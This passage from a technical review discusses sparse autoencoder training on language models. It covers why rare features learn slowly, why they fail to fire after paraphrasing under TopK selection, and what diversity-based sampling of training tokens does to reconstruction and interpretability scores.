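Rare concepts are also learned slowly, a problem that Vafaii and colleagues set out to correct. The average update to an isolated feature's decoder vector is proportional to the probability that the feature fires. If frequencies fall as 1/i over 16,384 features, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent. A simplified analysis of Adam, the usual training algorithm, gives a ratio of at least 128. Their correction divides out the frequency, and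 in their idealised theorem all features then learn at the same rate.

Their method also benefited more from larger dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, its single-feature probing accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 features, while two BatchTopK variants gained about 0.006. The method also infers activations differently, so the correction for rarity may not explain all of the improvement.

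A candidate pool further delays the learning of rare features. If a rare feature enters the pool in only one of every ten batches in which it fires, it receives a tenth of the updates. Norm selection during training can therefore prevent a rare feature from ever growing strong enough to be selected. A rule that admits some weak features at random, such as random pivoting, would at least update it occasionally.

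### Rare features when the wording changes

A rare feature may not fire reliably even if the dictionary has learned it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of K. They then paraphrased texts and measured how often a feature active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. For rare features, the average rate fell from 64.5% at K = 32 to 49.7% at K = 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as K increased. Features that fired on at least half of the inputs stayed active more than 95% of the time.

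The rare features were often close to the cutoff for the top K, where a slight change in score can push a feature out. Those nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues then added a training term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the rate for rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% and barely worsened reconstruction.

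The account fits other models less well. In Gemma-2-9B, rare features became slightly less reliable as the dictionary grew with K fixed at 64, and the new training term did not help. Huang and colleagues counted a feature as rare if it fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is far more often than the average feature in a large dictionary fires. They excluded rarer features because they had too few examples. Some dropouts may be correct, since a feature that detects a particular word should stop firing when the word disappears.

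For selection, these results favour computing scores before the top-K step, despite the disadvantages of pre-activations. Suppose the cutoff is 3 and a paraphrase lowers a feature's pre-activation from 3.05 to 2.95. Its contribution to a squared norm falls from 9.3 to 8.7 if the score uses pre-activations, but to zero if it uses the final codes. Leverage and volume scores computed from the codes would also change abruptly. This change matters most for a rare feature in a small batch, where one or two tokens can account for its entire squared norm.

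### Choosing tokens by diversity

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random and diverse selection, but of training tokens, which are rows of the matrix, rather than features. Its diversity method, farthest-point sampling, repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Like column-pivoted QR, it favoured activations with large norms. The 5 million activations it chose from Gemma-2-2B had an average norm 29% above that of the full data, and at 50 million the excess was 19%. Random sampling left the average unchanged and generally gave better reconstruction. Farthest-point sampling gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons across models and architectures. In two of the ReLU configurations on Gemma-2-2B, however, no gap in score exceeded 0.014, which is below the 0.016 that *Are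 Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives as the limit for chance differences on this test.

The experiment therefore slightly supports the idea that a diverse selection can improve interpretability but worsen reconstruction. It can't show whether diversity or the larger norms caused the higher scores. Training on tokens sampled by norm alone would separate the two explanations.
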